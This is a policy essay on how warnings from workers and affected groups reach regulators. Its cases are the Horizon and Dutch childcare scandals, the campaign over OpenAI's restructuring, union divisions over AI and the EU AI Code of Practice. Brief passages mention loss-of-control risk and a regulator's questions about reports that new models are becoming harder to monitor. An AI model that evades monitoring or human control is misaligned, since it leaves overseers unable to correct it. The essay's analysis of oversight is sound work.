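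*Who's Got the Power* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that no federal privacy law in the US adequately protects workers from monitoring aimed at unions, though some states have made progress. In one of its examples, consultants compiled files on hospital employees to score their union risk, described some as "lazy" or "money-oriented", and collected information about their families and finances. Employees with such files might notice nothing, or only that their manager had become colder toward them.

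Because outsiders depend on leaks and legal cases, known examples are a poor guide to how common hidden scoring is. If 40 employers all used it and each had a 5% chance of exposure every year, the public would know of two after one year and about nine after five. Someone who tracked news reports would think the practice was spreading rapidly, although the number of employers using it had not changed, and would still have missed more than three-quarters of the cases.

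Exposing workplace monitoring can also make later evidence less reliable. Workers who discover that an employer analyses their survey answers and Reddit posts have good reason to be more careful in both, and EPIC warns that monitoring may deter people from organising. If a regulator then surveys the same warehouse and hears fewer complaints, conditions may have improved or staff may have become afraid to answer honestly. The regulator could make it safer for workers to answer honestly by surveying them away from work and keeping their answers from the employer. It would still need a legal right to inspect the software, because workers can't report systems they don't know about.

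## Case histories of who raised the alarm first

Case histories can show who noticed a problem first, which interviews and surveys seldom do. Letters, court papers and official reports record who complained, when, and how long the authorities took to agree. Case histories are a much poorer test of how accurate warnings are, because people write histories of the warnings that came true.

Two of these cases involve public bodies that wrongly accused thousands of people, and two involve OpenAI's power. None was an existential catastrophe, so they can't show whether anyone would recognise one in time.

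### The Post Office and its accounting software

Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, but the case is relevant because a powerful institution trusted a computer's records over the people who used it. The British Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in about September 1999, and faults in the software sometimes made it report losses that had never happened. Postmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to cover these losses, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

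Insiders were the first people known to have noticed the faults in the Post Office's Horizon system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. According to Computer Weekly, a working group heard in June 1999 that the project would not be delayed despite serious problems. Postmasters noticed later, but they began complaining almost as soon as they had the system.

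One of them was Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales and told the Post Office that Horizon's figures were unreliable. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. According to a 2019 High Court judgment quoted in evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, he was openly challenging Horizon at the time and believed that this was why he lost the contract.

Many postmasters have said that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem. This was false, but they couldn't easily have found that out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 12,000 branches has a 2% chance of a false loss in a given year. About 240 postmasters would have one, and the helpline could receive 240 calls. If each of those postmasters talked frankly with ten others, there would be only about an 18% chance that any of the ten had had one too, so roughly four out of five would still think they were alone.

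Some victims could not take part in this kind of comparison. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry describes a postmaster who was so depressed that he did not respond when his sister told him others were complaining of unexplained losses. She had also told him about the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which Bates and others formed in 2009, about ten years after Horizon's launch.

The Post Office dismissed the complaints throughout. A former senior technical manager told the inquiry about confirmation bias, and Computer Weekly reports that investigators were so sure postmasters were falsifying their accounts that they did not look into the alleged faults. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who heard the postmasters' case against the Post Office, found that their national federation was not independent of the Post Office, which funded it. This was institutional capture of the workers' own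 organisation, and anyone who consulted only the federation would have been told that Horizon was sound.

The courts also failed as a check. Most of the people prosecuted were convicted, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that about 7.5% were acquitted. Anyone who judged the postmasters' complaints by those verdicts in 2008 would have concluded that most were false. An official record can be a poor test of a warning when the institution accused of the error also supplies the evidence.

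In 2019, Fraser accepted the main arguments of about 555 claimants. By 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair, Railton (2025), admitted that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". Nobody knows how many individual complaints about Horizon were mistaken. When Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions together in 2024, ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people.

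Postmasters were right about the immediate cause but could not see much of what lay behind it. They did not know what Fujitsu's engineers knew, or that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. Few would have noticed that from 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales no longer had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records. This legal change shifted power from people accused on the basis of computer records to whoever owned the computer, and a lawyer was much more likely to notice it than a postmaster.

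### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and reclaims it if they were not entitled to it. For years it applied the rules so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. It also treated many of them as fraudsters.

In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases and argued that the office had no proper grounds for stopping the money. Her financial interest in the agency's survival made it easy for officials to discount what she said, but it also gave her a reason to keep going. Because she handled many cases, she could compare files that no individual parent had seen.

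The National Ombudsman agreed with the parents in August 2017, finding that the tax office had treated 232 families unfairly and should compensate them. Five months earlier, the tax office's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had reached a similar conclusion in a memo. Managers did not act on it, and Parliament did not see it until 2020. In the meantime, two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for documents.

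A parliamentary committee confirmed the scandal in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts, which had upheld the harsh reading of the rules for years. The government resigned in January 2021. The people affected had been right for more than six years before the state fully admitted it. That count starts in 2014, which is probably too late, because the compensation scheme covers cases going back to 2005. Parents who complained in those earlier years without a determined lawyer left far less of a record.

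AI did play a part in this case, because from 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to choose which benefit applications to check. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and judged this discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications were not told why the model had flagged each one.

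Parents could not have learned about the model from the letters they received, and the clerks handling their files could not have explained its scores. Some parents suspected discrimination because so many of those affected had foreign backgrounds. But only a regulator with the power to demand the tax office's records could establish how the calculation used nationality.

The algorithm caused only part of the scandal, though some later accounts blame it for all of it. Human investigators went after the Eindhoven parents because they suspected the agency, and the rule that turned small errors into ruinous debts came from an interpretation of the law. A parent who complained of having to repay everything over one missing receipt had identified a more important cause than one who blamed a computer.

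### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Postmasters and parents raised the alarm after the harm had begun, whereas campaigners tried to stop a change in who controlled OpenAI before it took effect.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that the non-profit controlled. The press reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to end this control, and OpenAI set out its plan that December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider the public interest as well as profit, and the non-profit would own shares in it but no longer control it.

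In January 2024, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to examine whether OpenAI's non-profit was still pursuing its charitable purpose. A year later, a coalition of Californian non-profits, including the San Francisco Foundation, asked the attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. More than 50 organisations had joined the effort by April 2025. They argued that the non-profit's control of OpenAI was itself worth a great deal, and that the public would lose it if investors took over.

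Former OpenAI employees supplied evidence that the non-profits did not have. Twelve of them asked to file a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. They said OpenAI's leaders had cited control by OpenAI's non-profit to recruit people and to reassure staff who worried about safety. Other former employees joined law professors and AI researchers in signing *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

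OpenAI answered that it needed more money than it could raise under its existing structure, and that the plan would create one of the best-funded non-profits in history. It also suspected that Musk was behind some of the opposition. In 2025 it sent legal demands for documents to several non-profits that had criticized it, including the San Francisco Foundation, and said it was entitled to ask who funded them. Several recipients described this as intimidation.

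In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 with conditions the attorneys general had negotiated. The non-profit received about 26% of the new company and the right to appoint its directors.

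The documented part of the campaigners' warning was correct, because OpenAI's plan would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI had published the plan, so nobody had to detect this. The campaigners contributed a legal argument about why losing that control mattered, testimony from former employees, and enough pressure to make two public officials look closely at the plan.

Nobody can check the prediction that OpenAI's original plan would have led to a dangerous concentration of power, because OpenAI changed course. Successful warnings often have this problem, since they prevent the outcome that would have shown they were right. Critics say the non-profit's control is now mostly a formality because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Anyone can look up who the directors are, but judging whether they will put the mission first means predicting how they will behave under pressure.

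The campaign's timing is less impressive given that it came more than five years after OpenAI created a for-profit arm and began taking investors' money. The pressure to weaken the non-profit arguably started then.

### The union confederation's list

The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) represents 200 million workers through its member unions. Since 2024 it has published an annual list of companies it accuses of undermining democracy. In early November 2026 it added OpenAI, the private equity firm Apollo and the French conglomerate Bolloré. Syndicalisme Hebdo's *La CSI désigne les entreprises qui menacent la démocratie* quotes the ITUC's argument that such companies no longer seem content to influence democratic institutions from outside and seem to be trying to take political power directly.

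The 2024 list is a warning about power concentration and institutional capture from ITUC, the largest workers' organisation in the world, but it did not depend on anything workers had seen. *Corporate Underminers Of Democracy*, which explains the list, describes a search through publicly available research, in consultation with allied groups, union federations and researchers. An academic could have written the same warning from the same sources. By contrast, a union's own legal complaint produced the documents that Breese describes about Amazon, which was already on the list.

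Some facts about the political influence of OpenAI and its leaders are well documented. *Don't Trust Trump?* (Claypool, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, Leading the Future, a political group opposed to AI regulation, raised $140 million for the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI executives were among the group's funders.

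The wider industry is also lobbying hard. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all US federal lobbyists were working on AI issues. That figure measures interest in AI policy more than the power of AI companies, because it would also include lobbyists for film studios or hospitals who want stricter rules.

Describing these facts as "undermining democracy" is a political judgment. Companies and trade unions both lobby and fund campaigns, and people disagree about when this becomes illegitimate. In *The Greatest Threat To Democracy In 80 Years*, the ITUC's general secretary, Triangle (2025), had already described a "billionaire coup" by far-right billionaires and politicians. People who share this view will see Altman's donation as part of the coup, while others will see it as a chief executive's attempt to stay on good terms with a new president.

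Researchers and a UN official have made similar judgments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways large AI companies capture regulation and found that shaping public narratives and getting around the law came up most often. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Later in November 2026, the UN's human rights chief said AI was governed in an almost mediaeval way, with a few tech barons holding power, according to AFP's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026).

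OpenAI presents itself as a supporter of sharing power and wealth. In April 2026 it published a 13-page policy paper calling for new taxes and stronger safety nets, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). The paper also proposed public wealth funds and democratic access to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* compares these proposals with the lobbying records of OpenAI and Microsoft and concludes that the paper is mainly reputation management. When the ITUC published its first list in 2024, five of the seven companies declined to respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

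The ITUC was late to list OpenAI. Several months earlier, foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey had ranked regulatory capture by AI companies among their top concerns. In February 2025, Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" (Euronews, 2025). The next day, the head of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, warned a summit in Paris about extreme inequality if workers had no part in decisions about AI. The two leaders described much the same structural risk 21 months before the ITUC listing.

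The ITUC's list can't be scored for accuracy either, because it is hard to think of an event that would prove OpenAI did not belong on it. By contrast, a postmaster who said that a £2,000 loss shown by Horizon was false was either right or wrong. The confederation could make its warning testable by predicting, for example, which laws the company will defeat and by when.

### When members gain from AI

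Workers do not all have the same interests. In the United States, building data centres has become a vital source of work for electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June was nearly 8% lower than a year before.

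North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 and, in April, a labour agreement for a data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. Unions whose members build data centres have also fought proposals to pause construction. The coalition belongs to the main US union federation, the AFL-CIO, which is a member of the ITUC. Within eight months, one part of the international labour movement had partnered with OpenAI and another had named it as a threat to democracy.

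Other unions disagree with the building trades. In August 2026 an official at an electricians' union in the Washington area argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of an office workers' union, replied in the *Guardian* that unions should jointly oppose data centres because of the technology they make possible. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) describes the same split between unions that want more protection and building trades that are already benefiting.

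Each side's position fits its members' interests. Office workers are more likely to lose work to AI, while electricians are more likely to gain it, at least during the construction boom. Neither side is necessarily wrong about the facts. An electrician may understand that data centres could help to concentrate power and still decide that steady work for hundreds of apprentices matters more. But he has less reason than an office worker to look for evidence of the danger, and his union has less reason to publish it.

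The pattern extends beyond construction to teaching. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president does not support a national pause on building data centres. There is no evidence that the partnership decided her position. But after what happened with the postmasters' federation, it seems reasonable to ask any union that gives evidence about an AI company to disclose its agreements with that company.

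The division also affects how unions treat complaints from outside their membership. Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and Mills Rodrigo argues that national union leaders have been reluctant to side with opponents because the labour movement is split. A regulator who relied on the AFL-CIO to represent affected people would therefore miss much of the local opposition, while one who spoke only to local protesters could miss the electricians, who are also affected.

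### Warnings that nobody remembers

All of these cases are well known because somebody eventually took the warning seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unions and campaign groups issue 1,000 warnings and 50 prove correct. If historians and journalists later remember 80% of the correct warnings but only 2% of the rest, they will remember 40 correct warnings and 19 false ones. The groups will then seem to have been right about two-thirds of the time, although only 5% of their warnings were correct.

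The best-known attempt to learn from old warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease, and records when someone first had good reason to worry and how long governments took to act. For example, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported on the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. One of the volume's twelve lessons is to use lay and local knowledge as well as specialist expertise.

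The histories support a mixed approach more than relying on workers alone. Deane was a trained inspector who visited many factories, and chemists predicted that certain gases would damage the ozone layer before anyone could have felt the effects.

The second volume includes a case where workers did find the problem. In 1977, men at a California pesticide factory talked to each other and noticed that few of them had recently fathered children. Medical tests then linked their infertility to the chemical DBCP. Yet company-funded scientists had reported in 1961 that DBCP damaged the testicles of laboratory animals. As with Horizon, people connected with the manufacturer had the first evidence, and the people affected made it impossible to ignore.

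Critics of the first volume objected that the agency had picked hazards that turned out to be real, which can teach readers that every warning deserves action. In response, the second volume included a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of 88 alleged false alarms. They concluded that in only four cases had regulators acted against a risk that did not exist or was far smaller than feared: a disease of corn crops, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and the US swine flu scare of 1976. In most of the others, they found that the risk was real, the science was still unsettled or no regulation had followed.

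The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped the programme after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder.

The figure of four false alarms in 88 cases, about 5%, can't be generalized to all warnings, because the cases came largely from critics of regulation's lists of famous disputes and were not a random sample. The count also includes only errors by regulators. If a union wrongly warned about a chemical in 1985 and every government ignored it, the case would not be among the four. Warnings from people with little power are especially likely to be ignored, so their mistakes are especially likely to be missing from the total.

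The review shows that many famous examples of needless panic were mislabelled, which is a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because someone has called it a scare. But the review does not estimate how often postmasters, parents or unions are right.

Disputes about environmental hazards are also easier to settle than disputes about structural AI risks, which makes the record of early warnings look better than it would for AI. Toxicologists can expose animals to a chemical and compare them with unexposed animals, so disputes about it often end. Nobody can compare the same society with and without a powerful AI company, so many warnings about power could stay in the "unsettled" group forever.

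A fairer test would start with warnings whose outcome nobody yet knows. Over three days that included 2 November 2026, LabourStart, the news list for trade unionists, linked to the ITUC's announcement, fears of AI job losses in Cyprus, a Canadian union's "red flags" for the federal budget and an Australian union's submission on data centres. Researchers could take every warning from such a list over a year, record what each one predicts and by when, and set aside those too vague to check. They could do the same for warnings from economists and AI safety researchers. Five years later, judges who did not know who had issued each warning could score them all, including those since forgotten.

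## Turning local reports into a finding about catastrophic risk

Scoring individual warnings could show how often unions or economists are right, but no single warning can establish that people everywhere are losing influence. That conclusion needs many observations from different places and a way of combining them that doesn't turn a widely shared mistake into a finding.

### Why more reports may not help

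Suppose 400 workers each report how much their say at work has changed over a year, and the true average change is a fall of 1 point on a 100-point scale. Individual reports vary a lot, with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points. The variance of the average of *n* reports is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two reports, which measures how much people's errors tend to go in the same direction. The variance of the sum of *n* reports contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging the reports divides this total by *n*², which gives the formula.

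If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is 100/400, or 0.25. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.5. A fall of 1 point is twice the standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

If ρ is 0.05, the variance is 100 × (0.05 + 0.95/400), or about 5.24, and the standard error rises to about 2.29, which is large enough to hide the fall. The survey would show an improvement about a third of the time. The 400 reports contain about as much information as 19 independent ones. Asking 40,000 people would only reduce the standard error to 2.24, because the first ρ in the formula is not divided by *n*.

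Nobody seems to have measured ρ for reports about influence at work. But a widely read story about lay-offs or a badly worded question could easily produce a correlation as weak as 0.05.

A steady bias is worse because it doesn't appear in the formula. If everyone understates the fall by 1 point, the average will approach zero however many people answer, and a larger sample will make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. German workers shared this kind of error when they judged other employers' pay by their own pay.

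Outside data can reveal such a bias. Suppose software logs from 20 offices show that the share of decisions staff overrule fell by 4 percentage points, but staff reported a fall of 2 points. Researchers could then correct the reports from offices without logs, though cautiously, because employers who share their logs may not be typical.

Sampling varied groups helps when errors are local. If ρ is 0.05 among colleagues and zero between workplaces, the standard error is 2.3 for 400 people at one employer but 0.7 for 20 people at each of 20 employers. Spreading the sample across employers doesn't remove an error that everybody picked up from the same news. To remove that error, researchers need people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as managers, customers and former staff.

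Repeating the survey removes a constant bias from the measured change. If workers overstate their influence by 5 points every year, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one year's score from the next year's. The error doesn't cancel if people's standards drift, as they did in the experiments with coloured dots, so the survey would also need some fixed cases for people to judge each year.

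### When accurate reports add up to a wrong answer

Local reports can all be accurate and still give a false picture of the whole. Suppose an AI supplier fails and 100 insurance offices each need ten experienced claims handlers to do the work by hand. Each manager correctly reports that the office could hire ten, because 300 are looking for work. Together the offices need 1,000, so 700 posts would stay empty. Averaging the reports would not reveal this shortage, because all the managers are counting on the same 300 people.

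*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to restore it. Its scale of human agency runs from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only people's influence at the time of the assessment. The score also doesn't show how influence is distributed, so 0.5 could describe a society where everyone has some influence or one where half the people have none.

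Workers' reports are mainly evidence about the first condition. They could also provide evidence about the second by recording what happens when someone tries to reverse a change. If 50 employers tried to return decisions to staff and 45 succeeded, the loss is probably still reversible. If the number of successes fell to 10 over several years, that would be much more worrying than a fall in average influence. It still wouldn't prove that the loss is permanent, because that depends on what happens in the future.

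### From a complaint to a model

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of disempowerment for each system they discuss. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content people still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

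Many of these indicators are hard to define, and workers could help with that. Suppose an insurer's records show that a person approved all 1,000 of last week's decisions, but the claims handlers had time to read only 100 of the files. A statistician who relied on signatures would conclude that AI made none of the decisions, when it effectively made 900.

A complaint from one office could contribute to a judgement about catastrophe through the five steps below.

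| Step | Example | Who is best placed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | "I need a manager's signature to overrule the software" | Workers and people subject to the decisions | Fear, or getting used to the change |
| Common category | Loss of authority to overrule | Unions and advice groups that see many cases, with social scientists | Grouping unlike complaints to fit a theory |
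| Indicator | Share of decisions that staff read and can reverse | Statisticians, with workers checking the definition | Counting signatures instead of real review |
| Trend | The same measure each year across many employers | Statistical agencies and regulators | Changing samples or standards |
| Expert model | Whether losses in different sectors reinforce each other and remain reversible | Economists, political scientists and AI researchers | Wrong assumptions that no one outside the field checks |

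The people who write the reports should also see the later steps. A modeller might assume that an office could go back to manual work within a month, and a claims handler could point out that nobody hired in the past three years has done it. The system also needs a place for reports that don't fit any category, or it will find only the problems its designers expected.

Detecting a trend requires years of comparable data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that longitudinal studies, or methods like those used in time-series forecasting, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. But it argues that even for military AI, researchers first need a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment.

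The expert model is currently the weakest step. Kulveit and colleagues want to know how changes in one system affect another, for example through AI's role in lobbying. They also list basic open questions, including how to tell helpful AI assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and where the tipping points are. They acknowledge that many of these systems can't be measured against an external reference point. Good reports can improve a model's inputs, but they can't replace the missing theory of when a loss of influence becomes permanent.

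### What the EU Code of Practice covers

A finding about structural risk is useful only if somebody has to consider it. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to comply. Its safety rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, always require companies that sign to assess four risks:

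- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

None of these four risks covers gradual disempowerment. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but a company could keep that ability while the people whose work the model replaces lose their influence over the economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the four risks as largely traditional AI safety concerns, and reports considerable tension during drafting over whether to focus on extreme dangers.

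The Code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks. In listing possible risks, they must draw on examples that include economic security, democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power". Structural risks can therefore be listed, but each company decides whether a listed risk counts as systemic, using criteria that only partly suit structural risks.

Gradual disempowerment fits some of the Code's criteria well, because it could trigger other risks and be difficult or impossible to reverse. But it fits poorly with the requirement that a risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, because employers might replace many people with cheap models that are two years old. The Code also focuses on risks stemming from a particular model, and if ten developers each supply a tenth of the market, each could fairly say that its model changes little.

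The Code lists surveys, interviews with laypeople and community consultations only as examples of how a company might gather information, so a company could choose web searches and literature reviews instead. Anonymous reporting channels and regular talks with affected people are likewise only examples of how to monitor a model after release.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, offers a firmer route. Companies must take into account relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel when they compile their lists of risks. A union federation with good evidence of a trend could therefore try to persuade the AI Office to send that evidence to every company that has signed. Each company would still judge whether the risk was acceptable, which is a problem when the risk is that company's own power.

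### Who had a say in the drafting

Some civil society groups thought the drafting process favoured companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. According to the campaigners, other participants could do little in workshops except upvote questions and comments with emojis. A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had been structurally favoured and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels.

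There is a reasonable case for separate meetings with developers, since they know how their models work and would have to follow the rules. The same argument applies to workers, who know how employers use the models. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also accused the Commission of giving a few US companies privileged access, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Kroet (2025) reports another complaint, that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

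The Code's content caused a separate dispute. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations and individuals objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. They feared that companies would stop investigating these risks and select only the ones they wanted. Outside assessors could then assess only the risks a company had chosen.

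The letter's signatories answered three arguments for the change. The first was that the Code should resemble the safety frameworks companies already had. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully. The second was that such harms arise more from particular products than from the underlying model. They replied that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have. The third was that systemic risks must come from especially powerful capabilities. They disputed this because the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact.

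The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. The third draft listed these risks for "potential consideration", while the final text instructs companies to draw on them when compiling their lists. The letter may have helped, but it's hard to know how much because members of the European Parliament had made similar objections.

Counting the letter and the opinion piece as two independent warnings would overstate the evidence, because Oueslati is affiliated with The Future Society, which signed the letter. The letter concentrates on fundamental rights and child abuse material and does not raise job losses or concentrated economic power, so inviting civil society does not ensure that anyone will speak for workers.

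### What company risk processes leave out

Companies' own safety frameworks are usually narrower than the Code. Bengio and colleagues found that most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, although several companies added sections on manipulation and misalignment in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consultation on how much risk to tolerate because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators.

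*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of the risk management process. The problems it lists include how to turn consultation with affected people into concrete action. It classifies this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on the principle but organisations don't carry it out well.

Another problem is that companies usually set their limits by what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that such limits are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal. Those risks would include an insurer's staff losing authority.

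Companies can also have a shifting baseline. Many measure the extra risk of a new model against their previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each release is 5% riskier than the one before, and the company considers a 5% increase acceptable. After 15 releases the risk will have more than doubled, although the company found each increase acceptable. Experts, like workers, need a fixed baseline to detect this kind of gradual change.

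Existing incident databases don't fill the gap because they tend to miss gradual changes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. Monitoring after release is also largely voluntary and fragmented.

### Union contracts and other channels

The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels the EU has opened for complaints. Any person or organisation can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, and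 people who work with AI developers can use a confidential whistleblower tool.

The table compares some of these channels with others open to workers.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it could obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract | Members at a particular employer | Disclosure of software, access to logs and a say in how the employer uses them | Doesn't bind the AI developer |
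| Developer's feedback form | Users of the model | A correction to a fault | The developer holds the reports |
| Complaint to the AI Office | Anyone | An investigation of a suspected breach | A structural change may break no rule |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with AI developers | Internal evidence that outsiders lack | Most people managed by AI work elsewhere |
| Public incident database | Usually anyone | A record that others can search | Favours dramatic events |

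Union contracts bind the employer, who decides whether staff may overrule the software. They can require the employer to answer questions, which a feedback form cannot do. But a contract covers only one employer or industry, and it weakens if AI replaces the members who could strike to defend it.

Unions could overcome part of this limitation by pooling what they learn. If a federation's contracts required 200 employers to answer the same three questions every year, it would have answers it could compare. The questions might be what share of decisions staff can reverse, how long they have to review each one, and whether the employer has tried to work without the software. The federation would have to publish the answers even when they weakened its bargaining position, or outsiders would have good reason to distrust the results.

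Public authorities could ask similar questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is seeking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. From December 2027, some organisations will have to complete it before they start using a high-risk AI system and send the results to a regulator. Unions could propose a question about who has the authority to overrule the system. Answers in a standard form would be much easier to combine than letters of complaint.

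### Objections to participation

Critics of participatory methods argue that organisations can use them to look accountable without giving anything up. Ziosi and colleagues mention a related charge of "pluralism washing", which researchers have made against technical attempts to build many viewpoints into AI without addressing inequalities of power. Eunews reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the EU drafting process after the third draft, complaining that the draft "does not contain a single concrete provision" against AI's dangers to reliable information.

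Leaving stops the organisers from using a respected group's name, but it also means one fewer critic takes part. Groups that stayed saw the wording on rights improve a little. Participants can protect themselves better by agreeing conditions before they start, such as funding that the company doesn't control, the right to publish their findings, and a written reply to each finding. If an organiser refuses all of these, leaving is probably the better choice.

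Others object that participation can't scale to general-purpose models because they have too many uses for any organiser to consult everyone affected. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, describe participatory methods as expensive and hard to scale. They used language models to simulate affected people and list the risks of chatbot companions. They then split 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries into 11 teams, and gave each team either the simulated list or one written by 45 AI practitioners as a starting point. The teams with the simulated list named more risks, including more systemic ones.

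This is an easy way to start a discussion, and Zhou and colleagues present it as an aid to participation rather than a replacement for it. But the experiment only counted and classified risks, so it doesn't show that the additional ones were real. If hundreds of workshops began from the same machine-written list, their results would also be more correlated, so the organisers would learn less from each extra workshop.

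The objection is weaker for measuring trends than for finding rare problems. A random sample of 400 people is about as precise for a country of 80 million as for one of 8 million. But if a problem affects one workplace in 1,000, a random sample of 400 workplaces has about a 67% chance of missing it. Regulators therefore need surveys to track common changes and an open reporting channel to learn about rare problems.

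The objection that participants lack power is harder to answer. A company can ignore even an excellent report from workers, and formal complaints can meet a narrow response. After a complaint about how the Code handles energy reporting, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to clarify its position that it has no power to assess individual elements of the Code. If that position stands, a group that objects to the Code omitting a particular risk may struggle to get a ruling.

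The AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The second question shows that a regulator can act on gradual trends as well as sudden accidents. However, this trend concerns the models themselves, so it falls more clearly within the Act than workers' bargaining power does.

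One way to give participants more power is to agree in advance what will happen if an indicator crosses a threshold. For example, a labour regulator could be required to inspect contracts and logs if the share of decisions that staff can reverse fell by 10 percentage points across an industry. The regulator would only have to find out why the share had fallen and whether employers could still restore it, and nobody would have to prove that a catastrophe was coming.
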